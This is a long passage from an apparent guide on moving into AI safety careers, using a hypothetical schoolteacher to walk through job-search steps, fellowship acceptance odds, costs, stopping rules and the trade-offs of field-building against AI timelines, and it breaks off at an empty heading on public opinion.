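A marking scheme for AI tutors wouldn't pay our schoolteacher's rent, but it could help her get hired, because an employer can judge her work from it. Todd told 80,000 Hours that people with no background in AI can get into operations, communications or policy in a couple of months. He recommended a guide by Matt Beard, who has talked to hundreds of career changers as an adviser at 80,000 Hours. Beard thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can make the move within three months.

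### What to do, in order

She starts with the basics, which take a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening. She knows enough when she could talk for half an hour with someone at an AI safety conference and convince them that she understands the main problems and a few proposed solutions. She also needs opinions, even tentative ones, about how fast AI will progress and which organisations have a sensible plan, because interviewers will ask for them and for her reasons.

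Next she finds out which jobs suit her by trying small pieces of the work, each of which should take a weekend or a few evenings. She could host a discussion evening to try programme management, or write a response to a think tank's report to try policy. Beard advises people to consider more options than they naturally would, then narrow them down. If a test bores her or makes her miserable, it is useful to learn that before she applies to do the same work full time.

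Then she talks to people who do the jobs she likes. Todd suggests asking them how someone with her skills could help, and what she should do next to be in the best possible position for a particular job in three months. Half an hour of this may teach her more than a month of reading. It may also lead to a referral, which saves the employer time, though plenty of people get hired without one.

Beard would put about a quarter of her applications into dream jobs and half into her main target. The rest can go to jobs outside AI safety that would teach her something useful. Some vacancies close after a couple of weeks, so she should set up email alerts.

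She also needs a piece of work to show people. Advisers often tell newcomers to write in public, which suits a policy analyst much better than an operations manager. When Emily Marais, the freelance web designer, questioned this advice, a hiring manager agreed and said applicants should show success at whatever they want to be hired for. Our schoolteacher could run an introductory evening for twenty teachers, then publish the plan, the budget and a page about what went wrong.

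Finally, she shows that work to people who hire and changes it, or her choice of job, based on their feedback. Todd treats the project as spare-time work, and Beard discusses applications before conversations. The order matters less than sending the first application early, because an employer may take weeks to reply.

### A twelve-week calendar

This timetable assumes ten hours a week, or 120 hours in all. A teacher might manage about five hours a week in term time, so she could start in the summer holidays or spread the work over six months.

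| Weeks | Reading | Tests and project | Conversations | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 6 hours a week | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5–8 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 9–12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

At the end of week four, she tries the half-hour conversation with someone in the field. If they have to keep correcting her, she reads for another month before going on. She should also be able to name one or two kinds of job she wants and have sent one application, even if she expects it to be rejected.

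By the end of week eight she should have had about eight conversations, sent three applications and finished her project. Someone who hires for the job should have criticised the project. If she has heard only praise, she hasn't asked the right person or the right question.

At the end of week twelve, she counts the applications that got past the first stage. If any led to an interview invitation or a work test, she has a good reason to repeat the last four weeks. If none did, repeating them is unlikely to help.

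In the table, she has 32 hours left for applications, enough for eight at four hours each. She would need about an 8% chance of an offer from each to have an even chance of getting at least one, assuming the outcomes are independent.

### How good the odds are

Fellowships are the most visible way into the field, and most are for researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, which runs one, says it typically accepts about 3% and that similar programmes accept 1% to 5%.

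There are also far fewer places for everyone else. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, the April announcement by Kairos and Constellation, counts about 20 research fellowships with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows this year, compared with seven other programmes with around 300. Those seven train journalists, policy staff, communicators, university organisers and founders, so hardly any of the 300 places would suit a would-be programme manager. The count leaves out the Generator Residency, which took 27 people this summer. Having fewer places limits how many times she can try, but it doesn't necessarily make her odds worse, since those also depend on how many people apply.

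If each application had a 3% chance of success and the results were independent, the chance that n applications all failed would be 0.97^n. She would need 23 applications for about a 50% chance of at least one offer. The eight in her calendar would give her about a 22% chance.

The results aren't independent, though, because the same person sends every application with the same CV. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) logs seven applications to technical research programmes. The acceptance rates it gives are the ones yeedrag had heard.

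| Programme | Hours spent | Acceptance rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 9 | 18% | Offer |
| MATS | 22 | 8% | Rejected after a work test |
| Astra | 17.5 | Not given | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | 3.5 | 1% | Offer |
| LASR | 4 | Not given | Withdrew before the final interview |
| MARS | 4 | Not given | Rejected in the second round |
| CHAI | 3 | Not given | Still waiting |

Three offers would be very unlikely for an average applicant, but yeedrag had already published a research paper and spent a summer testing AI systems for weaknesses. The applications took an average of nine hours each, so 23 would take 207 hours.

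As an invented example, suppose 10 out of every 100 applicants have a 21% chance at each programme and the other 90 have a 1% chance. The average is still 3%. After 23 applications, nearly everyone in the first group has an offer, but only about a fifth of the second group does. Overall, 29% of applicants have an offer, compared with 50% if everyone had a 3% chance at each programme.

She doesn't know which group she is in, but she will find out from the replies. Her chance of being in the first group starts at 10% and falls to about 1% after ten straight rejections. She can learn very little from one or two rejections, because reviewers may have only minutes for each application, similar programmes look for different things, and even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. SPAR, for example, first rejected yeedrag, apparently because of a misunderstanding, and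 reversed the decision after two surprised mentors contacted yeedrag and yeedrag spoke to the organisers.

Applicants' odds probably vary even more for generalist jobs. If hundreds of people apply and only a handful meet the core requirements, as Kairos and Constellation say, then each of that handful might have a one-in-four chance while almost everyone else has none. So Beard can be right about the people he has in mind even though the average odds are terrible.

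His evidence is weaker than it sounds, however. He says that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps, but that doesn't show how many people followed them and found nothing. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells would-be engineers to expect about a year of training and job hunting. One experienced professional told interviewers this year that the hiring process for a single job, managing a small team, had eight stages and took eight months. Three months is long enough to find out whether employers are interested, but our schoolteacher shouldn't count on having a job by then.

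### Four people who tried

Marais's unpaid website work had led to no contract after six months, although advisers on two careers calls had told her that the field needed her skills, and more people at a conference in London had said she was on the right track. Commercial work paid her bills, but she treated it "like a side project".

A software developer in Canada prepared much more thoroughly and did worse. After studying philosophy at Oxford and working in software for five years, the developer took a master's degree in international affairs to help AI researchers and policymakers understand each other. They wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, completed a government internship, and regularly sent a senior official summaries of AI safety research. They then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, including ones advertised only internally,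 and to organisations connected with a major international report on AI safety. None of the applications led to an interview, and the developer gave up a year after the internship ended.

In a postmortem, the developer blamed a shortage of such jobs in Canada, too little direct policy experience and the lack of a good plan for getting an interview. The developer had planned to use examples from government reports and hearings to show interviewers that researchers and policymakers were talking past each other, but never got the chance. People who should have known kept saying that the developer sounded "super-qualified".

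The third person had a background much like our schoolteacher's. After ten years as a school principal in Abu Dhabi and some evaluation work in London, the principal became an adviser at Successif, which helps professionals move into AI safety. The successful search took about fifteen months and more than 170 logged actions. Roughly 40% of the effort went into applications and work tests, and the rest was split evenly between learning, meeting people and small projects. One project, a review of how BlueDot checked the quality of its course facilitators, drew directly on the principal's experience of running a school. A careers adviser who had earlier hosted a conference session with the principal made the referral that led to the job.

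The fourth, a software engineer, expected to need several years of preparation but found a job in AI policy three months after leaving software. The engineer had been volunteering at an AI safety centre run by a friend. Someone organising an international policy event asked the friend to suggest candidates. The engineer had already seen the advertisement and ignored it, because it described an internship for a student with event-planning experience. The friend knew the engineer was available and got in touch anyway. The job lasted nine months, with little supervision, and was the hardest the engineer had ever done. The engineer advises anyone in that position to insist, before accepting, on a fixed amount of mentoring each week.

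Ability doesn't obviously explain who got hired. The two who got jobs each knew someone who had worked with them and knew of a vacancy. Marais had worked with people too, but their organisations already had her work for free. The developer had the most senior contacts, but none had a suitable job to fill. The principal and the engineer also took work that somebody already wanted done, whereas the developer was offering to fill a gap that employers hadn't noticed. Marais may just be at an earlier stage, since the principal had no job after six months either.

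Four stories can show how people get hired but not how often. The principal warns readers about survivorship bias, and the developer advises them to look for a decent sample before deciding anything. Most people who give up probably never write about it. Seven of the 18 career changers interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had reached a point where continuing felt unsustainable, but the 18 aren't a representative sample either.

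### Paying for it

Resigning to look for work is expensive and may not lead to a job. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models someone who takes unpaid leave and applies for jobs at a steady rate. The attempt breaks even when each application's chance of success equals the cost of the application divided by the value of getting the job.

Suppose, with invented figures, that our schoolteacher loses £3,000 for every month without pay and sends two applications a month, so each application costs her £1,500. If getting the job is worth £50,000 to her, counting the good she would do and any change in pay, an application is worth making only if it has at least a 3% chance of success. Larger savings would let her apply more times, but they wouldn't change that threshold. If she keeps her job and applies in the evenings, each application takes a few hours but loses her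 no pay, so the chance she needs is far lower.

Pivotal offers a similar calculator for fellowships in *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* It multiplies the chance of acceptance by the value of a place, adds £10 for what the applicant learns, and subtracts the cost of her time. Suppose she spends three hours on the form and values that time at £75 in total. The fellowship pays £7,500, she gives up £10,000 in salary, and she values the other benefits at £8,000, so a place is worth £5,500 to her. With a 3% chance of acceptance, applying is worth about £100 to her, so she should apply.

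That holds only if her school will take her back. If she would have to resign, and would then lose another £10,000 while looking for a teaching post, the place is worth minus £4,500 and she shouldn't apply, however good her chances are. She should ask her head about unpaid leave before applying.

The programmes that pay best usually involve moving. MATS gives its autumn fellows $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. The Generator Residency offered $6,000 a month with housing and travel, but it ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August, and few teachers have a summer holiday that long. Ochotnicka, an event and programme manager who has taken four BlueDot courses and is still looking for a role, points out that many experienced people can't leave their families and jobs for a residential programme.

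For someone in that position, shorter or part-time routes are better. Lateral Workshop, the three-day programme that two of the Generator residents were setting up, is fully funded and would take only a long weekend. She could also facilitate an evening course, as the principal did, or drop to four days a week at school and take on a small paid project. Volunteering is useful too, but she should agree in advance how much she will do. Marais had heard rumours of organisations exploiting people who will work for nothing because they care about the cause.

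She could also apply for a career-transition grant. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* recommends treating a refusal as evidence against the move and staying in the current job. Funders make mistakes, but they have compared her with other people attempting the same move, which her friends can't do.

The people encouraging her don't bear the consequences if she fails. In that model, the value to the field of encouraging more applicants depends on how much they differ in ability. If a few are far better than the rest, it may be worth persuading thousands to try so as to find them. If applicants are mostly alike, each extra one adds little, because the runner-up would have done the job almost as well. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. Advisers and employers could help by publishing how many people try and how many succeed.

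### Staying well

Ten hours a week on top of a full-time teaching job is a lot. Beard thinks half an hour a day for several months gets people further than a few frantic weekends they can't keep up. Cold Takes advises people to work intensely but sustainably and warns against treating this as a time to be a hero. It also says that people who can't find a great fit should stay out of AI jobs while they build skills, rather than rush into a mediocre one.

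The developer in Canada was already burnt out from programming when they started the career change. By the end, they had lost motivation, stopped reading, and found a year of waiting too long to put their life on hold. People who are losing heart also write worse applications, so carrying on while exhausted lowers their chances of being hired. Our schoolteacher should plan a week off every month and at least one evening a week without reading about AI.

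### Rules for stopping

A job search is hard to judge well midway because stopping feels like admitting the effort was wasted. She should write down her rules for stopping before she starts and give a copy to somebody who will hold her to them. These examples are invented.

1. If ten applications for one kind of job produce no interview or work test, she stops sending them and asks someone who hires for that job to read two. Say she has been applying to manage fellowships, and the reader tells her that nothing on the form shows she can choose between applicants. She rewrites it around the school admissions she used to run. If five more applications fail, she tries another kind of job.
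2. If she reaches three final rounds without an offer, she keeps going but works on whatever the employers criticised. Two of them say that her budgets were careless, so she takes over the accounts for the school's trips and waits a term before applying again.
3. She sets a limit on the money. She drops to four days a week, which costs her £500 a month, and puts aside £6,000 to cover it. When that is gone she goes back to full-time teaching, even if an interview is coming up.
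4. She sets a date. She starts in September, and if she has no offer by the end of the following August she stops looking for at least a year.
5. She limits unpaid work to twenty hours for any one organisation. After a weekend spent planning its conference, she asks for a paid contract or an introduction to someone who is hiring, and moves on if she gets neither.
6. If she sleeps badly or dreads the work for two weeks running, she takes two weeks off. If it happens again within a month, she ends the search and talks to her doctor.

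The first rule would have helped the developer in Canada most. The fact that no employers replied was a sign to change the target, and it came long before the developer lost motivation.

An applicant who narrowly missed a place should reapply, but one who applied for the wrong kind of programme should switch. Rejection letters are a poor guide to which case applies. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares letters from more than 20 organisations and finds that almost all of them invite the applicant to try again, whether she nearly got in or never had a chance. ML4Good, which runs training courses, is an exception and has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant. When the letter doesn't help, the stage she reached is better evidence.

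That comparison also ranks programmes by how much preparation they need. For generalists, it places Lateral Workshop and BlueDot's Context Week near the low end and the Generator Residency one step higher. Its compiler filled in the grid with an AI's help and admits that the placements are debatable, but the grid gives a rejected applicant some idea of what to try next.

She may change a rule if she learns something new, such as that an employer wants to interview her. Encouragement from people with no job to offer doesn't count, since Marais and the developer both had plenty of it. If she stops, Todd suggests spending a year or two learning a useful skill in another field, or helping from the job she already has. She can also keep in touch with the people she met. The engineer got a job from an advertisement that had seemed not to fit, and only because a friend remembered to ask.

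## Field-building: the options, and whether they pay off in time

Suppose our schoolteacher has stopped applying for jobs. She still knows a hospital manager, a retired civil servant and a former pupil who works in computer security, and any of them might be better at this work than she is. If she persuaded one of them to take it up, she might achieve more than she would have in her own job. Field-builders try to do this deliberately, through groups, courses, events and training programmes.

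### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal, who funds field-building at Coefficient Giving, gave the standard argument for it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026). Suppose you could take a little time from direct work (research, policy or anything else aimed at the problem itself) and use it to get an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career. You would nearly double what you achieve in a lifetime, because you would add your friend's whole career and lose only a little of your own work. People in the field call this the multiplier argument.

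Bergal thinks many of the latest hires at leading research and policy organisations could found a field-building organisation, or join one early, and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doesn't know how many of them could do this, but thinks those who could should strongly consider it. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, would also like researchers to do more field-building alongside their research, because he thinks the two help each other.

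Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and wants more people to start projects it can fund, so she has a reason to make the work sound good. But she also gave up working on technical grants, which used to take half her time, because she thought field-building did several times as much good.

The argument for recruiting suits a non-specialist better than a researcher in one respect. A good researcher who recruits instead gives up good research, whereas our schoolteacher may be giving up a job that the next-best candidate would have done nearly as well. But she adds a whole career to the field only if her friend wouldn't have joined anyway, stays in the field and starts early enough to matter.

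### What people say brought them in

Bergal's main evidence that people can be persuaded comes from surveys her team ran in 2020 and 2023. The team asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four things had most influenced their careers, without suggesting any answers. Of the 329 respondents in 2023, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named an effective altruism conference and 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing.

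She warns that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, so the sample probably includes too many people who owed their careers to those organisations. Respondents also knew which funder was asking, and may have thought first of programmes it paid for. The answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now.

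Even with better sampling, a survey of people in or near the field couldn't show how many others attended the same programmes and did nothing afterwards. Respondents who named a programme as an important influence may also have taken the same path without it. About 197 respondents named a funded programme. If those programmes were decisive for one in ten of them, the programmes added about 20 careers, and if they were decisive for half, nearly 100.

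Some of the career stories Bergal collected describe people who would have entered the field anyway, only later. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance grants, guessed that friends at Oxford had sped up her entry by about six months. Julian Hazell, another grantmaker, would probably have found a way in regardless, but a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. The founder of Apollo Research, however, says the organisation definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. If our schoolteacher speeds somebody up by six months, she adds half a year of work, which is worth having but much less than a career.

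### What each option demands

The times and costs below are rough estimates for someone starting small, not published figures.

| Option | Time | Money | What she needs to know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a local or university group | 3–5 hours a week | A room and some food | The material of an introductory course |
| Facilitating a course | 2–4 hours a week for several weeks | None | The same, and how to lead a discussion |
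| Organising an event | 20–60 hours for an evening or a day | Little, unless people stay overnight | What the guests could do next |
| Volunteering on a shared project | 5 hours a week for a month or two | Usually none | Who would use the result |
| Advising career changers | 1–2 hours a person | None | Current vacancies and what employers want |
| Working for a training programme | Full time | Pays a salary | Several weeks to several months of context |
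| Founding a training programme | Part time for a pilot, then full time | A grant | Enough to choose the participants and teaching |

A group needs a regular time, some shared reading and an organiser who reliably turns up. The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative retrospective 2025-2026* reports that the student group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in a year it calls an outlier. Its organisers recommend identifying promising members and having experienced organisers spend a lot of time with them, especially one-to-one. They also think people underrate being punctual and professional, and our schoolteacher has twenty years' practice at both. UBC AI Safety's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports a more modest result at the University of British Columbia, with about seven former participants now working in the field. One founder, who had started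 the group partly because of the multiplier argument, expected more because the students seemed so interested.

Large groups take far more work. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, a reading circle of about 15 students grew into two large organisations in three months, but several organisers had to work on it nearly full-time. *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* describes talks that took a lot of effort and achieved little, because the keenest members were just as happy with a social evening. The organiser was slow to drop the talks, partly because nobody had decided in advance what would make the group change its plans. Our schoolteacher could decide at the start to change the format if, after ten weeks, no member has taken a course, applied for anything or started a project.

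Facilitating a course is easier to start, because someone else has already chosen the readings. BlueDot and SPAR sometimes need facilitators or mentors, and 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* suggests asking even when they aren't advertising. She would lead discussions, notice who hadn't understood and help people decide what to do next. She could also publicise an online course to people she knows, which might take two hours. Neither is working if people enjoy the course but do nothing afterwards.

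Events suit people who are competent but not brilliant. Bergal thinks an event can change careers without being exceptionally good, whereas most people who write or make videos should expect a small audience. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* reports that about half of those who submitted work to one AI safety track at a student hackathon later took the introductory course or became engaged members. In BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*, a more intensive event held this autumn, 24 people spent four days reading primary sources, debating positions they hadn't chosen and getting feedback on their career plans. A dinner for eight colleagues and one person who works in the field would be a cheaper way to try running an event.

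*Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* recommends projects that established people have noticed but have no time for. It says that most would-be generalists who drop out do so after learning about the field but before they have any work to show, and a project could get them past that point. Newcomers can find these projects through SPAR, which now has mentors for generalists, or on Mangrove, a new platform for coordinating volunteers. Before starting a project such as a directory or a guide, our schoolteacher should find a specific person who will use it.

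Advising career changers takes the least equipment but a lot of knowledge, because bad advice can waste a year of someone's time. She could start with other teachers, whose skills she understands. Sometimes she should advise them to stay in their current jobs. One of Bergal's readers had met dozens of people who seemed under pressure to work on AI regardless of their experience or interests.

Training programmes offer full-time work. Kairos (2026) announced ten vacancies along with its $50 million grant. Generalist posts pay $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. 80,000 Hours warns that field-building is harder to explain to employers outside AI safety, and that moving into it from direct work is easier than moving the other way.

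Founders can also start small. MATS did, and it has since supported more than 630 researchers. But Gen Stream, a young London programme set up by early-career generalists, tells applicants that it may not run a cohort if too few suitable people are interested.

### What the Generator Residency has produced so far

The Generator Residency, the summer programme for generalists, shows what the work can involve. Its 27 residents spent the first weeks meeting people in the field and refining their project proposals, then carried them out over the rest of the summer. Most of the projects were field-building.

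- One resident interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety about their difficulties, then piloted workshops for people who had started managing without any training.
- Two planned an eight-day course in Washington for 15 technical professionals who were considering AI policy.
- Another arranged for 40 top debaters, half of them national champions, to spend a weekend learning about AI safety, in the hope that some would join the field.
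- One built Talent Commons, a directory in which organisations share what they know about applicants and participants who have agreed to it.
- One worked out how experienced organisers might be placed full-time with university groups that had promise but too few staff.

Our schoolteacher could have done several of these. The management workshops needed somebody who could interview people, find their common problems and teach. The debaters' weekend needed an organiser with access to an unusual group.

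Kairos calls the first cohort successful but hasn't said how many residents found jobs. Kairos and Constellation aimed to place most of the job-seekers in full-time roles within a year of the programme's end, so they have until August 2027. But two of the projects have continued past the summer. Kairos has made Talent Commons the first big task of a new team, and it now wants to fund regional organisers who each support several university groups. It also advertised on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board for someone to run and expand the residency.

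If every resident took the full stipend of $6,000 a month, stipends cost about $400,000, not counting housing and travel. That would be good value if ten people took up work they would never otherwise have found, but the selectors may have picked people who were about to get such jobs anyway. One resident was already co-president of Stanford's AI alignment group. Kairos and Constellation could find out by comparing how the residents did afterward with how applicants who narrowly missed a place did.

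Many residents were helping people find jobs in which they would help others find jobs. Each step may be sensible, but the effort is useful only if it leads someone to do direct work before it is too late.

### A calculation with a deadline

Suppose, with invented figures, that our schoolteacher can do a year of direct work or a year of field-building. The field-building brings in n extra people at the end of the year. They need another year before they are useful, and from then until dangerously capable AI arrives, each works as well as she would have. If T years remain when she starts, the recruits do n × (T − 2) years of work in total. To match her one year of direct work, n must be 1 ÷ (T − 2).

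With two years or less remaining, field-building yields nothing. With two years and three months, each recruit has three months of useful work, so she needs four of them to break even. With three years she needs one, and with eight years she needs only one-sixth of a recruit, or one person every six years.

Much depends on how quickly the recruits become useful.

| Years remaining | Recruits needed if they take 7 months | If they take 1 year | If they take 2 years |
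|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 2¼ | 1.5 | 4 | No number is enough |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | No number is enough |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Whether a recruit takes seven months or two years to start contributing hardly matters if ten years remain, but it determines whether field-building is worth doing if only three remain.

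She doesn't know T, so we return to the earlier example, in which AI arrived after 2, 8 or 20 years, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose each recruit stays in the field for at most five years. A recruit then adds 3.5 years of work on average, so she needs to bring in about 0.29 recruits a year to break even. If a year of work in the two-year scenario counts three times as much as in the others, she needs about 0.46. Field-building can therefore be the better bet even for someone who takes short timelines seriously, provided she can bring in one extra person every two or three years.

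Running a group in the evenings is even easier to justify. If it takes her a tenth of a full-time week, she gives up only a tenth of a year of direct work. To make up for that, she would need a one-in-thirty chance of bringing in one extra person if five years are left, or a one-in-ten chance if three are left.

People who would have joined anyway, but start sooner because of her, count for less. If they start six months sooner, each adds at most half a year of work, so she needs at least two of them even on a long timeline. But if only two years and three months are left, a recruit who started six months later would be too late to help, so getting that person to start sooner is worth as much as recruiting someone who would never have joined.

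The number of people she needs to recruit each year rises as the deadline approaches. Someone who reliably brings in half a person a year should recruit while more than four years remain, then switch to direct work. But 80,000 Hours says it is harder to move from recruiting to direct work than the reverse, so she should maintain the skills and contacts she would need for a direct job.

### How many people a field-builder brings in

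Nobody has measured n well. 80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now work full-time in AI safety. It argues that even if the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. If that took seven staff five years, n would be almost three careers per year of work. If the courses made people only 1% more likely to join, n would be just under 0.3, slightly too low to match direct work when five years remain and recruits take a year to become useful.

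Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time roles in AI safety after its programmes. It had three staff until January and has 12 now, so those placements took perhaps ten years of staff time. If one in four of the 80 wouldn't have joined the field otherwise, the programmes added about two people per year of staff time. Kairos thinks it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of the placements, which would raise that figure, but it is judging its own work. MATS warns that the responses to its 2025 alumni survey came mostly from engaged and successful alumni, and that their views of how much the programme helped them are subjective.

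These averages leave out the time of volunteers and mentors. They also come from some of the best-known programmes in the field, and an extra employee may add less than the average. A reasonable guess is that a capable full-time field-builder at an established programme adds between half a person and two people to the field each year. A beginner running her first group will probably add much less.

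### Whether the recruits will be ready

Bergal says that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, though she accepts that the worry about time is partly justified for secondary-school pupils. Kairos used to think that its most promising participants needed one to three years, and considered redirecting much of its work as a result. It now thinks they need five to nine months, mainly because people feel more urgency and take bigger risks, such as dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs.

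That estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of its university organisers. An ordinary participant probably takes longer. Someone familiar with the University of Chicago's group estimated that a very junior student needs more than three years to reach an organisation that does good research, even after the group has saved them about a year. People who leave university to save six months will also regret it if AI turns out to be fifteen years away, and a field-builder who encourages them to leave should tell them so.

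AI may also improve faster than the recruits do. One of Bergal's readers, who expects AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, thought that perhaps half of those who begin studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI at research. He would already put less effort into attracting complete beginners. Another replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand what is happening and what could be done, and little from research. The first reader conceded that his argument applies much less to policy and communications.

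The objection is a good reason not to spend the next two years teaching beginners to run standard experiments, which AI agents can already do, but a poor reason not to recruit a former diplomat. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* reaches a similar conclusion about research and advises groups to approach graduate students and professors. An organiser might send them relevant papers or tell them about funding, and visit their offices if they don't reply.

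Mentors are also in short supply. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. If our schoolteacher persuades a student to apply, the student will probably be rejected. If the student is accepted, they may take the place of somebody almost as good, and the gain is then only the difference between the two. Kairos says that the number of strong applicants has also risen, though more slowly, so finding more of them is worth less than it was.

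This objection is a reason to recruit people who can supervise others. At Georgia Tech, more than 30 students answered a call for researchers, and the group began six projects with professors as mentors and experienced organisers as research managers. Lateral Workshop instead looks for senior people, including those who know how to run organisations of 30 or more people. One such recruit might create places for several juniors who are already waiting.

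### Recruits who end up making AI more powerful

Some trainees will take jobs making AI systems more capable, known as capabilities work. When a reader raised this under Bergal's post, another replied with a hypothetical example in which 10,000 researchers work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a ratio of 10 to 1. If a programme then adds 500 people to each side, the ratio falls to 7 to 1 (10,500 to 1,500), so the programme seems to have helped even though half its trainees went into capabilities work.

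The arithmetic is right, and under simple assumptions the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is the right thing to look at. Suppose companies need 50,000 researcher-years to build dangerously capable AI. With 10,000 researchers they take five years, during which 1,000 safety researchers do 5,000 researcher-years of work. With 500 more people on each side, AI arrives about three months sooner, but safety researchers have done about 7,100 researcher-years of work by then. On these assumptions, the programme does harm only if it sends more than ten people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety. Someone from MATS thought the real limit was probably closer to a hundred.

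But the lost three months matter to anyone relying on politics. Lawmakers and treaty negotiators need time, and adding safety researchers doesn't make them work faster. Someone who thinks alignment research will fail and hopes for a halt should count this programme as a loss.

The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally productive. If each of the 500 who went into capabilities did as much as ten ordinary researchers, the effective ratio would be 15,000 to 1,500, which is 10 to 1 again, and AI would arrive after three years and four months. An effect that large is plausible. One critic counts the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the results of earlier efforts to build a movement around these risks, and thinks those companies would make field-building harmful on balance so far. Bergal replies that anyone who blames field-building for the companies must also credit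 it with the whole movement that takes the danger seriously. She also expects it to speed up AI much less in future, because so many other people and so much money now drive progress. Her second point is more convincing, because the first depends on what would have happened without the movement, which nobody can say.

A reader of Kairos's announcement pointed out a different problem. Suppose AI progress requires one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers, and high salaries attract plenty of people to capabilities. Each new safety researcher then lets a company put nine more capabilities researchers to work. The ratio returns to 9 to 1 and AI arrives sooner, even if no trainee moves to capabilities work. The reply about ratios doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that safety work doesn't help companies build more powerful systems. The problem is most serious for research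 that makes AI products reliable enough to sell, and hardly applies to drafting treaties or briefing legislators.

The invented programme sent a much larger share of its people into capabilities work than MATS seems to. In one analysis of MATS alumni, 49% were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, another 29% were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% worked on capabilities. Someone from MATS has since put the ratio at eight safety jobs to one in capabilities, which is much worse but still far from one to one. At that rate, a programme that sent 500 people into safety would send about 63 into capabilities, and the overall ratio would fall to 6.7 to 1. These figures depend on what counts as a safety job, particularly inside an AI company.

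Our schoolteacher can limit the damage by choosing whom she recruits and where she sends them. One commenter distinguishes programmes that steer people towards places with incentives to build more powerful AI from those that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation. By that test, a workshop that moves auditors into a regulator is fairly safe, while one that coaches engineers for interviews at AI companies is much harder to justify. After a year or two, she should also ask former participants where they work. If many have ended up speeding up AI development, she should change whom she recruits or close the programme.

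### What suits two, five and ten years

If she plans for two years, she should recruit only people who are ready to start. If she introduces the hospital manager to an organisation whose operations post would otherwise stay empty for another six months, she could add half a year of work with a few evenings of her own. Advising experienced people, making referrals and organising events that connect people already in the field fit this timescale, but starting a beginners' course doesn't. A full-time job in field-building makes sense only if it places people quickly.

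With five years left, a full-time field-builder needs about one extra recruit every three years, which looks achievable at an established programme. Facilitating courses, running workshops for professionals and managing a fellowship are reasonable choices. Running a university group can be too, if it concentrates on graduate students, staff and undergraduates who are about to leave. If a group spends most of its time introducing first-year students to the subject, many of them will become useful too late.

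With ten years, she can work with people who are a long way from being useful. She could build a strong undergraduate group, found a training programme or help researchers learn to supervise others, and a slow first year would matter little. This is also the only timescale on which recruiting school pupils makes much sense, but she shouldn't use her classroom for it, because her pupils can't easily ignore her and their parents sent them to be taught. She can teach them how AI works and what people disagree about without steering them towards a career.

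Since she doesn't know which timescale is right, she could facilitate a course one evening a week and make introductions for people she meets who already have the skills. She could start both within weeks without leaving her job. She should keep a list of the people she has helped and ask each of them a year later what they would be doing if they had never met her. If all of them would be doing the same work just as soon without her, she should spend those evenings on something else.

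## Explaining the risk to the public

Most people will never take a course on AI safety or meet anyone who suggests one, but an article, a video or a talk might reach them. Public explanation is also meant to change what some of them believe and move a few to act, and a video with a million views may do neither.

Todd told Qureshi that communications, which for him included individual writers as well as press officers, is a huge bottleneck. That doesn't mean the field is short of people who post about AI.

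### Ways to do it

A writer can start with one article in a newsletter or trade magazine whose readers already trust it. A journalist usually reaches more people and has an editor to catch mistakes, but must also report things that embarrass AI safety organisations. A translator can make a good explanation available to people who can't read the original. Words such as "alignment" have everyday meanings that mislead, so the translator needs someone who knows the field in both languages to check the translation.

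Speakers reach fewer people but can answer their objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk. The median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But this audience was already alarmed before the talk, and opinions formed in one evening may not last.

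Some programmes are for people who want to explain the risk full-time. Tarbell trains journalists to cover AI, and Frame trains people who make videos about it. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* describes a paid three-month programme for twenty people. It is full-time and in person, so it wouldn't suit someone with a teaching job. *Get Involved*, a guide for local volunteers, suggests much smaller efforts, from a single conversation to a half-day stall at an event.

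### What people already think

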